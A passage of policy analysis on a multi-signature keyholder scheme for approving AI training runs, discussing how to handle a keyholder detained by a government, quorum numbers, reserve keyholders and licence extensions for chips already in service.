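Lowering the number would reward the government for the arrests. Using reserves would very likely still give the government its way, even if the reserves were completely honest. If each of the three had the same four-in-nine chance of supporting the run, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (5/9)³, or about 83 percent. Stopping everything would instead let a government block all training by detaining one person.

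Keeping the number of required approvals at five seems best for new runs, although it makes obstruction easier. If five keyholders supported a run and four opposed it, arresting one supporter would be enough to block it. That is a weakness, but a delayed run can start later, whereas nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of a model that should not have been trained.

A vacancy can't last forever, as the delay on Akay's UN panel showed. A compromise would be to leave the seat empty for 90 days and then let the outside panel draw a reserve by lot from a list fixed beforehand. A run that the keyholders had rejected before the arrest should stay blocked until the detained person is free or the panel finds the arrest justified, so that the government can't overcome the rejection just by waiting.

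Chips already running services need a different rule. A majority of the keyholders who are still free could extend existing licences without changing any conditions, much as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lets a majority extend old rules. They could also sign short extensions in advance, as IANA learned to do with its signatures. Hospitals and businesses would then keep their AI systems, and nobody could use their needs to argue for approving a new run.

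If a keyholder is detained, her signature should not count, and neither should any approval she gave during a waiting period that has not ended. This rule should apply even if the police had a good reason to arrest her, so that nobody has to decide on the first day whether a charge such as drunk driving is genuine. She would keep her seat and salary until the panel had heard the case.
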